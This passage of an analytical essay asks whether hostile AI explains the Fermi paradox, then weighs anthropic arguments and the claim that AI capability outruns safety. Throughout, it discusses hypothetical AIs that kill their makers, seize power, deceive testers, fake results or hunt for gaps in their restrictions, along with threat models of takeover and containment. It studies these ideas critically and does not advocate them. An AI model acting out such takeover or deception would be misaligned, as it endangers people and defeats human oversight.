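There is an argument that this could happen everywhere. Species that evolve in a biosphere may tend to care about it, and among billions of individuals a few will always care to the point of recklessness. Self-copying starships probably need advanced AI, so every civilisation has to live with powerful AI before it can send one, and none could avoid the danger by leaving first.

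But although that shows every civilisation faces the danger, some could still survive it, just as most children survive childhood. Other AIs with different instructions would presumably be defending the power grid. The protector would also have to suppress industry for millions of years, so it would need to maintain its own technology for that long.

An AI that loved nature would also have little reason to stay at home. The brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, so an AI that wanted to save Earth's plants and animals would eventually have to move or shield them. If it objected to industry anywhere, it would want to find other industrial civilisations and stop them. It could get the materials for this work from lifeless asteroids without harming any living thing. This scenario leaves the sky silent only if the AI cares about its own planet alone, and even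 then only for a while.

A civilisation might also ban advanced AI out of fear, and so give up the machines it would need to reach the stars. To prevent expansion, the ban would have to hold for as long as the civilisation lasted, even though a single group could gain a great advantage by breaking it.

### Expansion that nobody notices

Perhaps the machines do spread and we have missed them. Ivliev expects an AI-run civilisation to send small, slow, inconspicuous probes carrying archives, instruments and perhaps genetic material. They would lie dormant for long periods, use little power, avoid living planets and copy themselves only within limits. I leave aside machines so fast that they arrive almost as soon as the light that would reveal them.

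Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that advanced civilisations had reason to avoid self-copying probes, because uncontrolled copying could spread through the Galaxy like an infection. Ivliev limits the copying for this reason, but replies that the danger doesn't count against making a few copies at a time. If each successful probe produced only two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

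The possibility of small probes weakens part of the evidence for silence. Astronomers have searched infrared data for galaxies whose starlight some civilisation has largely turned into waste heat, and found no obvious examples. Engineering on that scale is therefore rare, but such a search would not detect a billion ten-kilogram probes. Probes could also be in our own Solar System. Ivliev suggests looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, and notes that few people have searched for artefacts there.

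Yet Ivliev would expect some trace in or near the Solar System if even one old civilisation within reach had mastered this technology, so he counts the lack of any clear trace against quiet expansion as well as loud expansion. He allows that the probes may be much sparser than he expects or too small for us to have found, or that some universal rule may forbid them. But he thinks the simplest explanation is that no old, stable civilisation near us ever got that far. I would put less weight on the missing artefacts than he does, because people have searched so little.

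Quiet expansion also seems unlikely for a hostile AI. A machine that took its makers' planet because it wanted more matter would probably not settle for a dormant archive on an asteroid. If most machines limited their expansion and one in a thousand did not, that one would take whatever the others had left, and we would see it. Quiet expansion can therefore explain a silent sky only if every AI in our neighbourhood has stayed quiet over billions of years, including those that killed their makers.

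Ivliev places the difficult step just before a civilisation acquires a self-sustaining industry in space, and he thinks aligning and governing AI may be part of the difficulty. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, concludes that we might run into whatever silenced everyone else. If AI is the obstacle, though, it has to stop civilisations before any machines can look after themselves. That scenario amounts to the plague or the botched takeover, which would have to happen within the same short period and would be just as hard to extend to every civilisation.

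### Many accidents or one cause

In June 2026 the economist Ben Golub, Nathan Young, Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Gavin Leech discussed the problem on X. Leech offered an illustrative figure of 27 per cent per civilisation. If that is the chance that neither a civilisation nor its machines ever spread, ten independent civilisations would all stay silent with probability

0.27¹⁰ ≈ 0.000002

or about two in a million. Twenty-seven per cent is a generous allowance for all the ways in which an AI might end up dead, contented or discreet, and it still leaves the silence nearly inexplicable with only ten civilisations.

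The calculation depends heavily on the word "independent". If ten people each toss a coin, they will seldom all get heads, but if somebody has given them all two-headed coins they always will. Suppose you think there is a chance c that some single mechanism stops every civilisation and every machine. The probability of silence is then

c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ

and it can't fall below c, however large n is. If c is 10 per cent, Leech's two in a million becomes slightly more than 10 per cent. It stays at or above 10 per cent with a thousand civilisations, or with a billion.

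This makes some of the silent scenarios more plausible, but not others. Plagues and botched takeovers depend on who had access to what and which side moved first, so they should turn out differently on different planets. The probability of the same outcome on every planet is the product of the separate probabilities, which soon becomes too small to explain the silence. Dougan's and Popov's explanations could be true everywhere if there is a law about what machines can become or what rational minds will want. I have given reasons to doubt both laws, but even a doubtful law explains a thousand silent civilisations much better than a thousand separate accidents do.

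The shared mechanism must have almost no exceptions, though. If one civilisation in a million escapes it, it will still very probably silence all of a group of ten, but about 100 of the 100 million civilisations that Garrett's figures imply will escape.

A single early AI could also be the common cause of the silence. Yudkowsky mentioned that we might live in the territory of an older species whose AI lets newcomers get about as far as we have but forbids them to colonise galaxies. Another commenter on Lewis's essay imagined outposts buried deep in the crust of every planet, whose owners destroy any civilisation that seems likely to consume the Galaxy. Such scenarios need only one civilisation to have expanded and then hidden, so they avoid multiplying small probabilities. But the enforcers would have to catch every civilisation that tried to expand, and Alexander doubted that exterminators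 could manage this, because a superintelligent civilisation should be able to detect and neutralise a threat. These scenarios also drop the idea that AI destroys its makers, since the first AI may be doing what its makers wanted.

The most ordinary shared causes have nothing to do with AI. The commenter who imagined the buried outposts also suggested that the smallest set of mines, factories and skills that can sustain an advanced technology may be too large to fit in a starship. If so, neither living settlers nor machines could permanently leave their own system, and an AI that killed its makers would be confined there too. That would explain the silent sky even if every civilisation had built a hostile AI, but the filter would be the difficulty of interstellar travel.

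How strongly the silence supports a shared cause depends on the alternatives. Suppose that before looking at the sky you think it equally likely that ten civilisations came before us or that none did. If there were ten, you allow a 10 per cent chance that one mechanism stopped them all, and otherwise you use Leech's figure. That puts 5 per cent on a shared mechanism, 45 per cent on ten independent histories and 50 per cent on no earlier civilisations. After you find the sky silent, the probability of ten independent histories falls almost to zero, while that of a shared mechanism rises to about 9 per cent and that of no earlier civilisations to about 91 per cent. The 9 per cent covers every shared cause, including those that don't involve AI.

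## What our own position as observers implies about AI risk

If a hostile AI had reached the Solar System a million years ago, humans would not be here to observe it. We can only look out from a place that nothing has overrun, so the silence of the sky may be less informative than it seems. People who argue from that silence usually assume that we would have seen a hostile AI if one had been nearby. Our existence may also be evidence, because some theories about the filter allow for far more civilisations like ours than others do. Philosophers call this kind of inference anthropic reasoning, and they disagree about its rules.

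### Ten rooms or a thousand

An example from John Leslie and Nick Bostrom, retold in Mark Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, illustrates the disagreement. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

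In one thought experiment, a fair coin toss decides how many people are created and wake up in rooms, with tails creating a hundred times as many as heads. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some chosen class of them. There would be people in rooms either way, so waking up is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of tails stays at 50 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so tails becomes a hundred times as likely as heads.

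Then you open the door and find that your room number is 10 or lower. Everyone has such a number if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. Under both rules, this multiplies the odds of heads by a hundred.

| Rule | Chance of tails before you see the number | Chance of tails afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 1% |
| SIA | 99% | 50% |

If you replace room numbers with birth order, SSA produces the Doomsday Argument. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity will eventually number 100 trillion, we are in the first thousandth of all people, which looks like a coincidence. If humanity ends soon, our place is unremarkable, so SSA raises the probability of an early end. SIA cancels this effect, just as it returned the probability of tails to 50 per cent.

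### Three planets and three stages

The self-indication assumption (SIA) supports a different argument for pessimism. In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) applied three anthropic rules to Hanson's Great Filter and found that they generally make human extinction look more likely, though the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives different results under some premises.

Her simplest example has three planets and three stages of development, with humanity at the middle stage. Exactly one planet reaches the last stage, in which a civilisation spreads through space. The filter might come before the first stage, between the first and second, or between the second and third, and we initially consider these equally likely.

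| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching stage 1 | Planets reaching stage 2 (ours) | Planets reaching stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose that each planet has the same number of observers at every stage it reaches. Under SIA, we first weight the three worlds by their total number of observers, which gives odds of 3:5:7. We also know that we are at stage 2, as are one in three observers in the top row, one in five in the middle row and three in seven in the bottom row. Multiplying the odds by these fractions gives 1:1:3. The chance that the filter is still ahead therefore rises from a third to 60 per cent. With a million planets instead of three, the odds would be 1:1:1,000,000.

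The shift can overwhelm almost any initial confidence that little of the filter lies ahead. If eleven of the twenty-two factors of ten in Hanson's filter are still ahead of us, there are at least ten billion times as many civilisations at our stage as there would be if at most one factor were ahead. Someone who initially gave the larger late filter a one-in-a-billion chance would end up favouring it by at least ten to one.

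Our existence is evidence for a late filter even though we already know which planet we are on. A blogger had objected that other civilisations have different continents and histories, so only one could be ours however many there are, but later withdrew the objection in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*. Suppose an early filter would leave life on one planet in four, while a late filter would allow it on all four. Earth would then have a one-in-four chance of being inhabited under the early filter and would certainly be inhabited under the late one, so finding ourselves here favours the late filter by four to one.

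That reply works only if Earth could have been lifeless and we could have failed to exist. Someone who prefers SSA can answer that the inhabitants of whichever planet had life would have called it home and wondered about their luck. The argument about Earth therefore leads back to the disagreement about the coin.

### What happens to the chance of expanding

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out how large the shift should be in a more realistic universe. Civilisations at our stage appear at a rate γ, a share q of them go on to expand between galaxies, and the expansion moves at a fraction v of the speed of light. The number of civilisations that appear today in space nobody has taken is proportional to

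γ × e^(−γ × q × v³ × s)

where s is a number that depends on the history of the universe. A higher γ means more civilisations like ours, but also more expansions, which leave less room for newcomers. If few civilisations expand, or if they expand slowly, γ can be much higher before the universe fills up.

Olson and Ord treat γ as almost completely unknown, giving every order of magnitude across an enormous range the same initial probability. Under SIA, summing over those values divides the initial probability of each value of q by q. If you initially thought it equally likely that half of all civilisations expand and that one in a thousand does, SIA would make the lower figure 500 times as likely as the higher one.

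If a civilisation must survive several independent dangers before it can expand, the same correction applies to its chance of surviving each one. Olson and Ord conclude that a harmless cause, such as a widespread preference for staying at home, can't fully explain the low value of q. The risk of extinction must also rise if every civilisation has to face it.

In the model, the estimate of q stays the same whether a survey of the sky finds no expanding civilisations or several. The estimate is pessimistic simply because we appeared in unoccupied space. Only expanding successfully ourselves would restore the original estimate, and we would no longer need it by then.

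### An expanding AI under each rule

Grace noticed that the same reasoning makes one kind of AI disaster less likely. If an expanding AI lies in our future, the whole filter is behind us and there is only one civilisation in our position, whereas a late filter would allow many. SIA therefore lowers the probability of an expanding AI by the full size of the extra early filter it requires, and lowers the probability of a peaceful human expansion for the same reason.

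In Olson and Ord's model, q includes every expansion, whoever or whatever carries it out. In the earlier example, one civilisation in ten would expand if left alone, and a dangerous AI that replaces its makers nine times out of ten raises q from 0.1 to 0.82. Dividing by q then favours harmless AI by about eight to one. But if hostile AIs always break down after killing their makers, q falls to 0.01, and SIA favours dangerous AI by ten to one. SIA therefore raises the estimated risk of an AI that kills its makers and then breaks down, but lowers the estimated risk of one that spreads.

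SSA gives no such steady answer, because its answer depends on which observers are included in the reference class. Suppose Earth has three equally likely futures, ignoring other planets. In the first, people keep control of AI and eventually number 100 trillion. In the second, a hostile AI replaces them and creates enough minds to bring the total to 100 trillion. In the third, a disaster leaves nobody after the 100 billion people who have lived so far.

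| Future | SSA, if AIs count as observers | SSA, if they don't | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control and flourish | 0.1% | 0.05% | 33% |
| A hostile AI replaces people and expands | 0.1% | 50% | 33% |
| A disaster leaves nobody | 99.8% | 50% | 33% |

If AIs count as members of our reference class, a universe full of them would make our early position surprising, so the self-sampling assumption (SSA) strongly disfavours a hostile takeover. If they don't count, a takeover is equivalent to extinction under SSA, because no more people follow us, and it becomes far more likely than a long human future. The estimated risk therefore depends on whether AIs would have the kind of minds that belong in the reference class, which has no obvious connection with whether they would kill anyone. Even a settled theory of consciousness might not help, because there is no agreed method for choosing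 the reference class.

SIA leaves all three futures at a third because each contains the same 100 billion people in our position. In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace explains why SIA doesn't cancel the filter argument in the same way. SIA gives the same result as applying SSA and then multiplying each world's probability by its total number of observers. This multiplication undoes SSA's division by the total when worlds differ only in how many people come after us. But if worlds differ in how many civilisations have reached our stage, SSA may already favour those with more, and multiplying favours them further.

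In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, Grace argues that anyone who accepts something like SSA, SIA or full non-indexical conditioning should expect a larger late filter, without having to decide between them. Full non-indexical conditioning favours worlds where somebody is more likely to have exactly your experiences, and it generally behaves like SIA.

The agreement is weaker than that suggests. In the example with three planets, SSA leaves the probability of a late filter at a third if the reference class contains only civilisations at our stage. If the class contains all three stages, with equal populations, the probability is about 45 per cent, and it approaches SIA's 60 per cent if civilisations that spread through space have vastly more people. SSA therefore supports Grace's conclusion only if the reference class is broad.

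### When two alarms are better than one

Lewis pointed out that it is hard to believe in both a late filter and a hostile expanding AI. James Miller builds on this in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018), arguing that convincing evidence for both dangers might be better news than convincing evidence for only one.

Hearing two alarms that can't both be right may show that something is wrong with the alarms, even though more evidence of danger is normally worse news. Suppose you start with a 20 per cent chance of a late filter, 20 per cent of a hostile expanding AI, and 60 per cent of neither. You also think there is a 90 per cent chance that your way of judging dangers is sound. If it is, each alarm sounds only when its danger is real. Otherwise, each alarm sounds at random, half the time.

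| Alarms you hear | Late filter | Hostile expanding AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither alarm | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Late filter only | 90% | 2% | 7% |
| Hostile AI only | 2% | 90% | 7% |
| Both alarms | 20% | 20% | 60% |

A single alarm is probably right, and it lowers the chance of escaping both dangers to 7 per cent. Both alarms can occur together only if your judgement is unsound, so together they are no evidence about the dangers, and the chance returns to the original 60 per cent.

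The result depends on the alarms sharing a source of error. Suppose instead that each alarm always detects its own danger and has an independent 10 per cent chance of sounding falsely. The chance of escaping both dangers would then be 23 per cent after one alarm sounded and 13 per cent after both did, because two independent false alarms are unlikely.

Evidence about the two dangers comes mostly from different sources. A biologist who misidentifies a Martian fossil does not affect whether an AI system deceives its testers. Miller's conclusion therefore fits a person who tends to believe every prediction of doom better than it fits two separate research programmes. It also applies only to an AI that spreads. An AI that kills its makers and then stops working could be the late filter, so evidence for both dangers would be consistent, and very bad news.

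### If nobody could see them coming

Hostile AIs may be common but unseen because they travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it's too late* describes such an expansion as a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light. We could detect it only once its outer shell had reached us, and the rest would be close behind.

If an AI set out from 100,000 light years away, roughly the width of the Galaxy, at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, it would reach us about a hundred years after the light from its departure. At half the speed of light, we would have a hundred thousand years' warning. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that civilisations exist only where no such AI has arrived yet. Almost every young civilisation would therefore see an empty sky, even if AIs had already taken over most of the universe, so an empty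 sky is very weak evidence that no such AIs exist.

Olson and Ord's model can put numbers on this. Let A be the expected number of expansions that began early enough, and near enough, for their light to have reached us by now. A fraction v³ of them would have arrived already, leaving 1 − v³ that we could see coming. The chance that a place nobody has overrun also has an empty sky is

e^(−A × (1 − v³))

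If A is 100, this is about one in 10³⁸ at half the speed of light, but 74 per cent at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light. Taken by itself, the commenter's argument is right.

Carl Shulman replied that it leaves out how unlikely we would be to find an unoccupied place so late in cosmic history. If intelligent life were common and expanded at such speeds, the overwhelming majority of civilisations with empty skies would have appeared much earlier, before the universe filled up. In the same model, the chance that nothing has overrun a given place is

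e^(−A × v³)

and multiplying the two chances gives e^(−A). The speed cancels out. Faster expansion makes the sky emptier for those who are left, but leaves correspondingly fewer of them.

A grows as the universe ages. When A is 1, about 37 per cent of places are still both free and dark. When it reaches 10, only one in 22,000 is. If civilisations appeared equally often at both times, about 8,000 would see an empty sky at the earlier time for every one that did at the later time. The commenter conceded that finding ourselves both young and late was the worrying part.

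Whether we are late is uncertain. In the grabby aliens model, several hard evolutionary steps make civilisations much more common over time, so many appear shortly before unclaimed space runs out. But even in that model, expanding civilisations hold only about half the universe so far. Near-light-speed travel could plausibly explain why we haven't seen one or two expanding civilisations, but not a hundred.

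The commenter's argument could still work if we compared ourselves only with other civilisations that exist now, in places that have not been overrun. But that means choosing a very narrow reference class for SSA and ignoring the evidence of our date. Nobody could observe having been overrun, but a prisoner who survives a firing squad couldn't have observed being dead either, and still has good reason to wonder whether the soldiers meant to miss. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects a related argument that the historical record misleads us about catastrophic risks because we could never have discovered a past catastrophe that permanently wiped out life on Earth.

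### Simulated observers

Shulman also thinks that SIA, taken seriously, leads to a much stranger conclusion than a late filter. Xu set out the argument after interviewing him. A civilisation that had spread across galaxies could run detailed computer simulations of people at our stage, and even a small part of its resources might be enough to simulate far more of them than ever lived on real planets. If those simulated people had experiences like ours, SIA would count them all as observers we might be.

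Suppose expansion would produce a trillion simulated observers like us for every real one that a late filter would allow. SIA then favours expansion by a trillion to one, other things being equal. Since Grace's argument already relies on enormous shifts in probability based on the number of observers, Xu sees no consistent way to reject this one. SIA would favour universes where expansion is common enough for somebody to use most of the available matter. Beyond that point, how common expansion is would make little difference, so SIA would give no strong reason to expect a late filter among civilisations outside simulations.

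This also removes much of the penalty on an expanding AI, since an AI that had replaced its makers could run simulations too. But it is not especially comforting. Simulating one planet for a few centuries takes much less computation than simulating a civilisation spread across galaxies, so for most simulated people at our stage, somebody would probably switch the simulation off before their descendants reached the stars.

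Grace's argument also applies again if we assume we are not in a simulation. We then leave simulated observers out of the count and again give more weight to worlds with many real civilisations at our stage. People who hope to influence the distant future have a reason to care most about this case, because a real civilisation might affect whole galaxies and a simulated one probably can't.

### How much depends on the rule

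Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA. The standard objection to it is the presumptuous philosopher, another example that Xu retells. Physicists have narrowed the theory of everything to two candidates, equally supported by the evidence, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. As they prepare an experiment to decide between the two, a philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely. Most people feel the philosopher has gone wrong somewhere, although some defenders of SIA accept the conclusion.

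The filter argument makes the same kind of leap about biology. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, consider the possibility that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces human-level intelligence. SIA all but rules this out and makes it overwhelmingly likely that such intelligence evolves easily, before any fossil evidence is considered. They think some people will find this objectionable.

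The choice of rule changes the answer even when the astronomy is the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, applied both rules in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Under SIA, we should be almost certain that many expanding civilisations lie in our future light cone, the region that a signal sent from here today could eventually reach. Under SSA, we should be about 85 per cent confident that there are none. The SSA result also depends on unsettled astronomy. If we were certain that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life, expanding civilisations would be more likely than not under SSA too.

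The group generated a million simulated universes. In the one that best fitted our observations, about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours went on to expand. The rest include civilisations that chose to stay at home as well as those that died. The group describes this result as an instance of the SIA doomsday argument, though it is much less extreme than the odds Garrett's argument requires.

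Xu and Shulman prefer something like Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which is a method for deciding what to do rather than for estimating which world you are probably in. People can still disagree under this approach, because what they should do depends on what they value. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, people who want the largest total wellbeing should act much as if SIA were true, while people who want the highest average should act much as if SSA were true.

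Olson and Ord suggest a way to test SIA, at least in combination with their model. SIA lowers estimates of how fast anyone can expand, as well as estimates of q, because it divides the probability of each speed v by v³. If you thought 10 and 90 per cent of the speed of light were equally likely to be the practical limit, SIA would make you 99.9 per cent confident of the lower one. Olson and Ord therefore predicted that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to a nearby star at 20 per cent of the speed of light, would run into frustrating difficulties. If much faster ships turn out to be practical, that would count against the model or SIA, and against the extra risk of extinction they imply.

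The prediction is fragile, because a thorough search that finds nobody cancels the shift in v. If our telescopes would have spotted half of all visible expansions by now, confidence in the slow limit drops from 99.9 to about 63 per cent. Olson and Ord leave the true fraction open. A failed probe would be weak evidence for SIA in any case, since interstellar probes can fail for many ordinary reasons.

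Suppose someone who has studied AI systems puts the chance of a hostile expanding AI at 10 per cent. If that future needs an early filter a million times stronger than the alternatives do, SIA cuts the chance to about one in nine million. Allowing for simulations could reverse most of that cut, and SSA could raise or lower the estimate depending on whether AIs count as observers. The sky and the AI systems are the same in all these calculations. SIA gives an engineer about to test whether a system would try to seize power no more reason to cancel the test than it gave the physicists to cancel their experiment.

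## The argument that capability outrunning safety endangers us

None of the reasoning about empty skies and possible observers tells us how capable AI will become or how well people will control it. The local claim depends on both. It has four premises:

1. AI capability will reach a level at which one failure could do irreversible harm.
2. The more capable AI systems are, the more safety they require.
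3. When AI reaches the dangerous level, the safety achieved will fall short of the safety required.
4. Nothing else will contain the failure.

A failure might be a system that acts against its developers or one that obeys a murderous user. If all four premises are true, each year of the shortfall carries some chance of an existential catastrophe.

Writers often shorten this to the complaint that capability is growing faster than safety, which proves much less. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap as

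G = C(AI) − C(control)

where C(AI) is what AI systems can bring about, and C(control) is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt them. G widens whenever capability grows faster than control. A widening gap can be harmless, but a constant one may have been unsafe all along, and a narrowing one may still be too wide. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the subtraction is only a way of organising the question.

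Suppose a bridge can hold 40 tonnes, and the lorries crossing it grow from 5 tonnes to 20. The load is growing and the bridge isn't getting any stronger, but nobody is in danger. Now suppose another bridge holds 10 tonnes and engineers strengthen it by a tonne a year, while the lorries stay at 15 tonnes. Only safety is improving here, but the bridge is still dangerous for five years.

### How yearly risks add up

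Let h be the hazard rate for a year, which for small values is nearly the same as the chance of an existential catastrophe in that year. The risk over n years is

1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

The rates below are illustrations, since nobody has measured h.

| Hazard rate per year | Sum over 20 years | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1% throughout | 0.20 | 18% |
| 2% for five years, then zero | 0.10 | 10% |
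| 2%, halving every five years | 0.19 | 17% |
| 0.1%, doubling every two years | 2.05 | 87% |

At these rates, closing the gap after five years reduces the risk more than halving the hazard for the whole period. In the bottom row, the risk over the first ten years is only 6 per cent, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about the risk in the next.

The sum also assumes that we know the yearly risk. Suppose you think it is equally likely to be 4 per cent or zero. The average is still 2 per cent, but the risk over 20 years falls from 33 to about 28 per cent. Over 200 years it falls from 98 to 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that the yearly risk is zero and nothing accumulates.

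### Whether AI will become dangerous enough

*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), vigorously defends this premise. It argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Human brains could not keep growing without a wider birth canal, which would make walking harder, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. AI systems could also help design their successors.

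Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. An AI testing whether a drug works may have to wait for patients to recover. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year. It says progress might accelerate, but that frictions usually turn such growth into an S-shaped curve.

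The premise would still hold if AI progress slowed near the human level. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons could be a threat even if none of them were superintelligent.

An AI's power also depends on more than its intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki list other factors, including how independently a system acts, what resources it can use, what decisions people have handed over to it, and how closely it is connected to other systems. A brilliant program that only answers questions has fewer direct means of doing harm than a mediocre one that runs a power grid. So we can't use a test score to identify exactly when AI crosses the danger threshold, which depends partly on what people let it do.

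The claim that the harm would be irreversible needs its own defence. A financial crash, a war or even an unprecedented global disaster would probably leave survivors in many places, and they might rebuild. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why they couldn't. Permanent disempowerment is in one respect easier to imagine, because it needs no sudden disaster. People could hand over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back. But people can normally take back a decision they have delegated, so this claim also needs an explanation of what would make the loss permanent.

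### Whether more capable systems need more safety

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives this premise a mathematical form. Risk analysts often describe what a society will tolerate with a curve such as

F × N^α ≤ k

where F is how often an accident may happen, N is the number of people it kills, and α is at least one. If α is one, and a society accepts an accident that kills 10,000 people once in a thousand years, it should accept one that kills ten million only once in a million years. Yao infers that as capability grows without limit, the tolerable error rate falls to zero.

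That conclusion also requires the possible damage to grow without limit. If we count only people now alive, the damage can't exceed about eight billion deaths, and the tolerable error rate stops falling at some tiny figure above zero. The local claim holds even if the rate never reaches zero, because it depends only on the point that a system able to kill millions needs better safeguards than one that recommends films.

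Yao also suggests that a highly capable system may need an error rate below one in a billion. At a thousand decisions a second, even that rate would mean a catastrophe every 11.6 days. But this calculation counts every error as a catastrophe, when most mistakes do little damage and a second check may catch many of the others. How safe a system must be depends on what it is allowed to control as well as how capable it is. Greater capability can also offset some of the risk it adds, for example if AI systems find faults in other AI systems.

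### Whether safety must fall short

MIRI thinks a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. It expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like their present understanding and methods, but says a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to expect trouble with AI goals. Companies want AI workers that will advance their interests against competitors, so developers are deliberately building systems that take sides. Instrumental convergence could also bring a system into conflict with people over resources and control. If a lab produced an AI that left humanity alone and did mathematics instead, the lab would probably build another one that it could use. And training a model on answers that people prefer doesn't ensure that its goals will be suitable in unfamiliar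 situations.

These are reasons to expect alignment to be difficult. Yao claims to prove that machine learning cannot achieve perfect safety, and offers five mathematical barriers. In the table, a "policy" is a rule that turns every input into an output.

| Yao's barrier | What it assumes | How a real system might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policies fill no volume among all possible policies | A tiny change can always make a safe policy unsafe | A margin for error leaves room around a safe policy |
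| Checking that a policy is safe takes too much computation | The policy could be almost anything, and must never fail | Developers can choose designs that are easier to check |
| Rare disasters supply too few examples to learn from | The examples must come from the real world | Developers can simulate disasters or block the actions that cause them |
| Safety rules need more memory than a model has | Most of the rules are arbitrary and can't be compressed | A system can refuse or ask for help when it is unsure |
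| Training for capability damages safety | The two aims generally pull in opposite directions | Some training improves both |

Yao's own simulation shows how much the exact assumptions matter. Of 50,000 policies drawn at random, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard below the chosen limit of one in a hundred. Yao takes this as support for the theorem that safe policies have no volume, but random draws would almost certainly have missed a set with no volume altogether. The simulation used a looser standard of safety than the theorem, as any practical engineer would have to. Even if safe policies are rare among random draws, they may still be found by design, just as people write sentences although hardly any random strings of letters are sentences.

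The result about checking is sounder, but it is narrower than it looks. Yao shows that proving a policy perfectly safe belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists generally expect no fast method can always solve. The proof allows for an error rate, but only one smaller than the lowest rate an imperfect policy could have, which in practice means no errors at all. If a higher error rate is acceptable, ordinary testing can help. About 300 random tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one input in a hundred goes wrong. Reaching the same confidence for one in a billion would take about three billion tests. Yao is therefore right that high-stakes uses may need far more reliability than testing can demonstrate.

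Yao also has a good answer to the objection that the worst case seldom happens. Random tests are reassuring only if later inputs are also random. A capable system with bad goals would search for the one gap in its restrictions, and so would a human attacker. But this shows only that nobody can guarantee the safety of every powerful system in advance. Lacking a guarantee doesn't mean we are doomed. Nobody has proved that airliners can't crash, yet Yao puts the reliability of commercial aviation at about 99.9999 per cent.

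A more practical reply is that unsafe systems are less useful. A company can't hand over a month's work to an AI that fakes its results. Poor alignment therefore also slows the growth of useful capability, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix it. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety". His *Which Future?* (2026) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that quickly learned racial slurs from Twitter users in 2016. The embarrassment encouraged other companies to develop better ways of training their models. Airlines have similar incentives, and their deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years.

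Nielsen adds that markets supply safety well when failures harm customers quickly and customers can identify the cause. Markets did much worse with asbestos and polluted rivers. If an AI served its customers perfectly until it no longer needed them, they would judge it an excellent product up to that point. So the commercial incentive probably narrows the gap between capability and safety for everyday failures, but it does much less about rare ones that give no warning.

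### What else might contain a failure

Prominent people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about whether we could recover from a failure. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe present technology in much the same way, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether mistakes will be recoverable.

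LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. For example, everyone might have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a bug. Neither comparison is strong evidence. A spam filter can safely miss a message because one message rarely does much damage, and software full of bugs can still be safe if something else limits their effects.

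Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, expect physical limits to protect us. They were responding to a 2023 statement, signed by some of the field's leading experts, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. One species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips, data centres and repairs, so killing us would cut off its own supplies. Before it could manage alone, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. An AI that killed by force would need control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues think people could notice the danger and intervene at each of these steps.

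Their argument is good evidence against a sudden takeover by a program with no allies and no machinery. It is weaker against a slow one, because people would profit from passing each checkpoint. A company that automates a mine is trying to lower its costs, and no single mine would make humanity dispensable. A hostile AI could also wait until it no longer needed people. Checkpoints on the way to machine independence also do not stop a person from using AI to cause a catastrophe.

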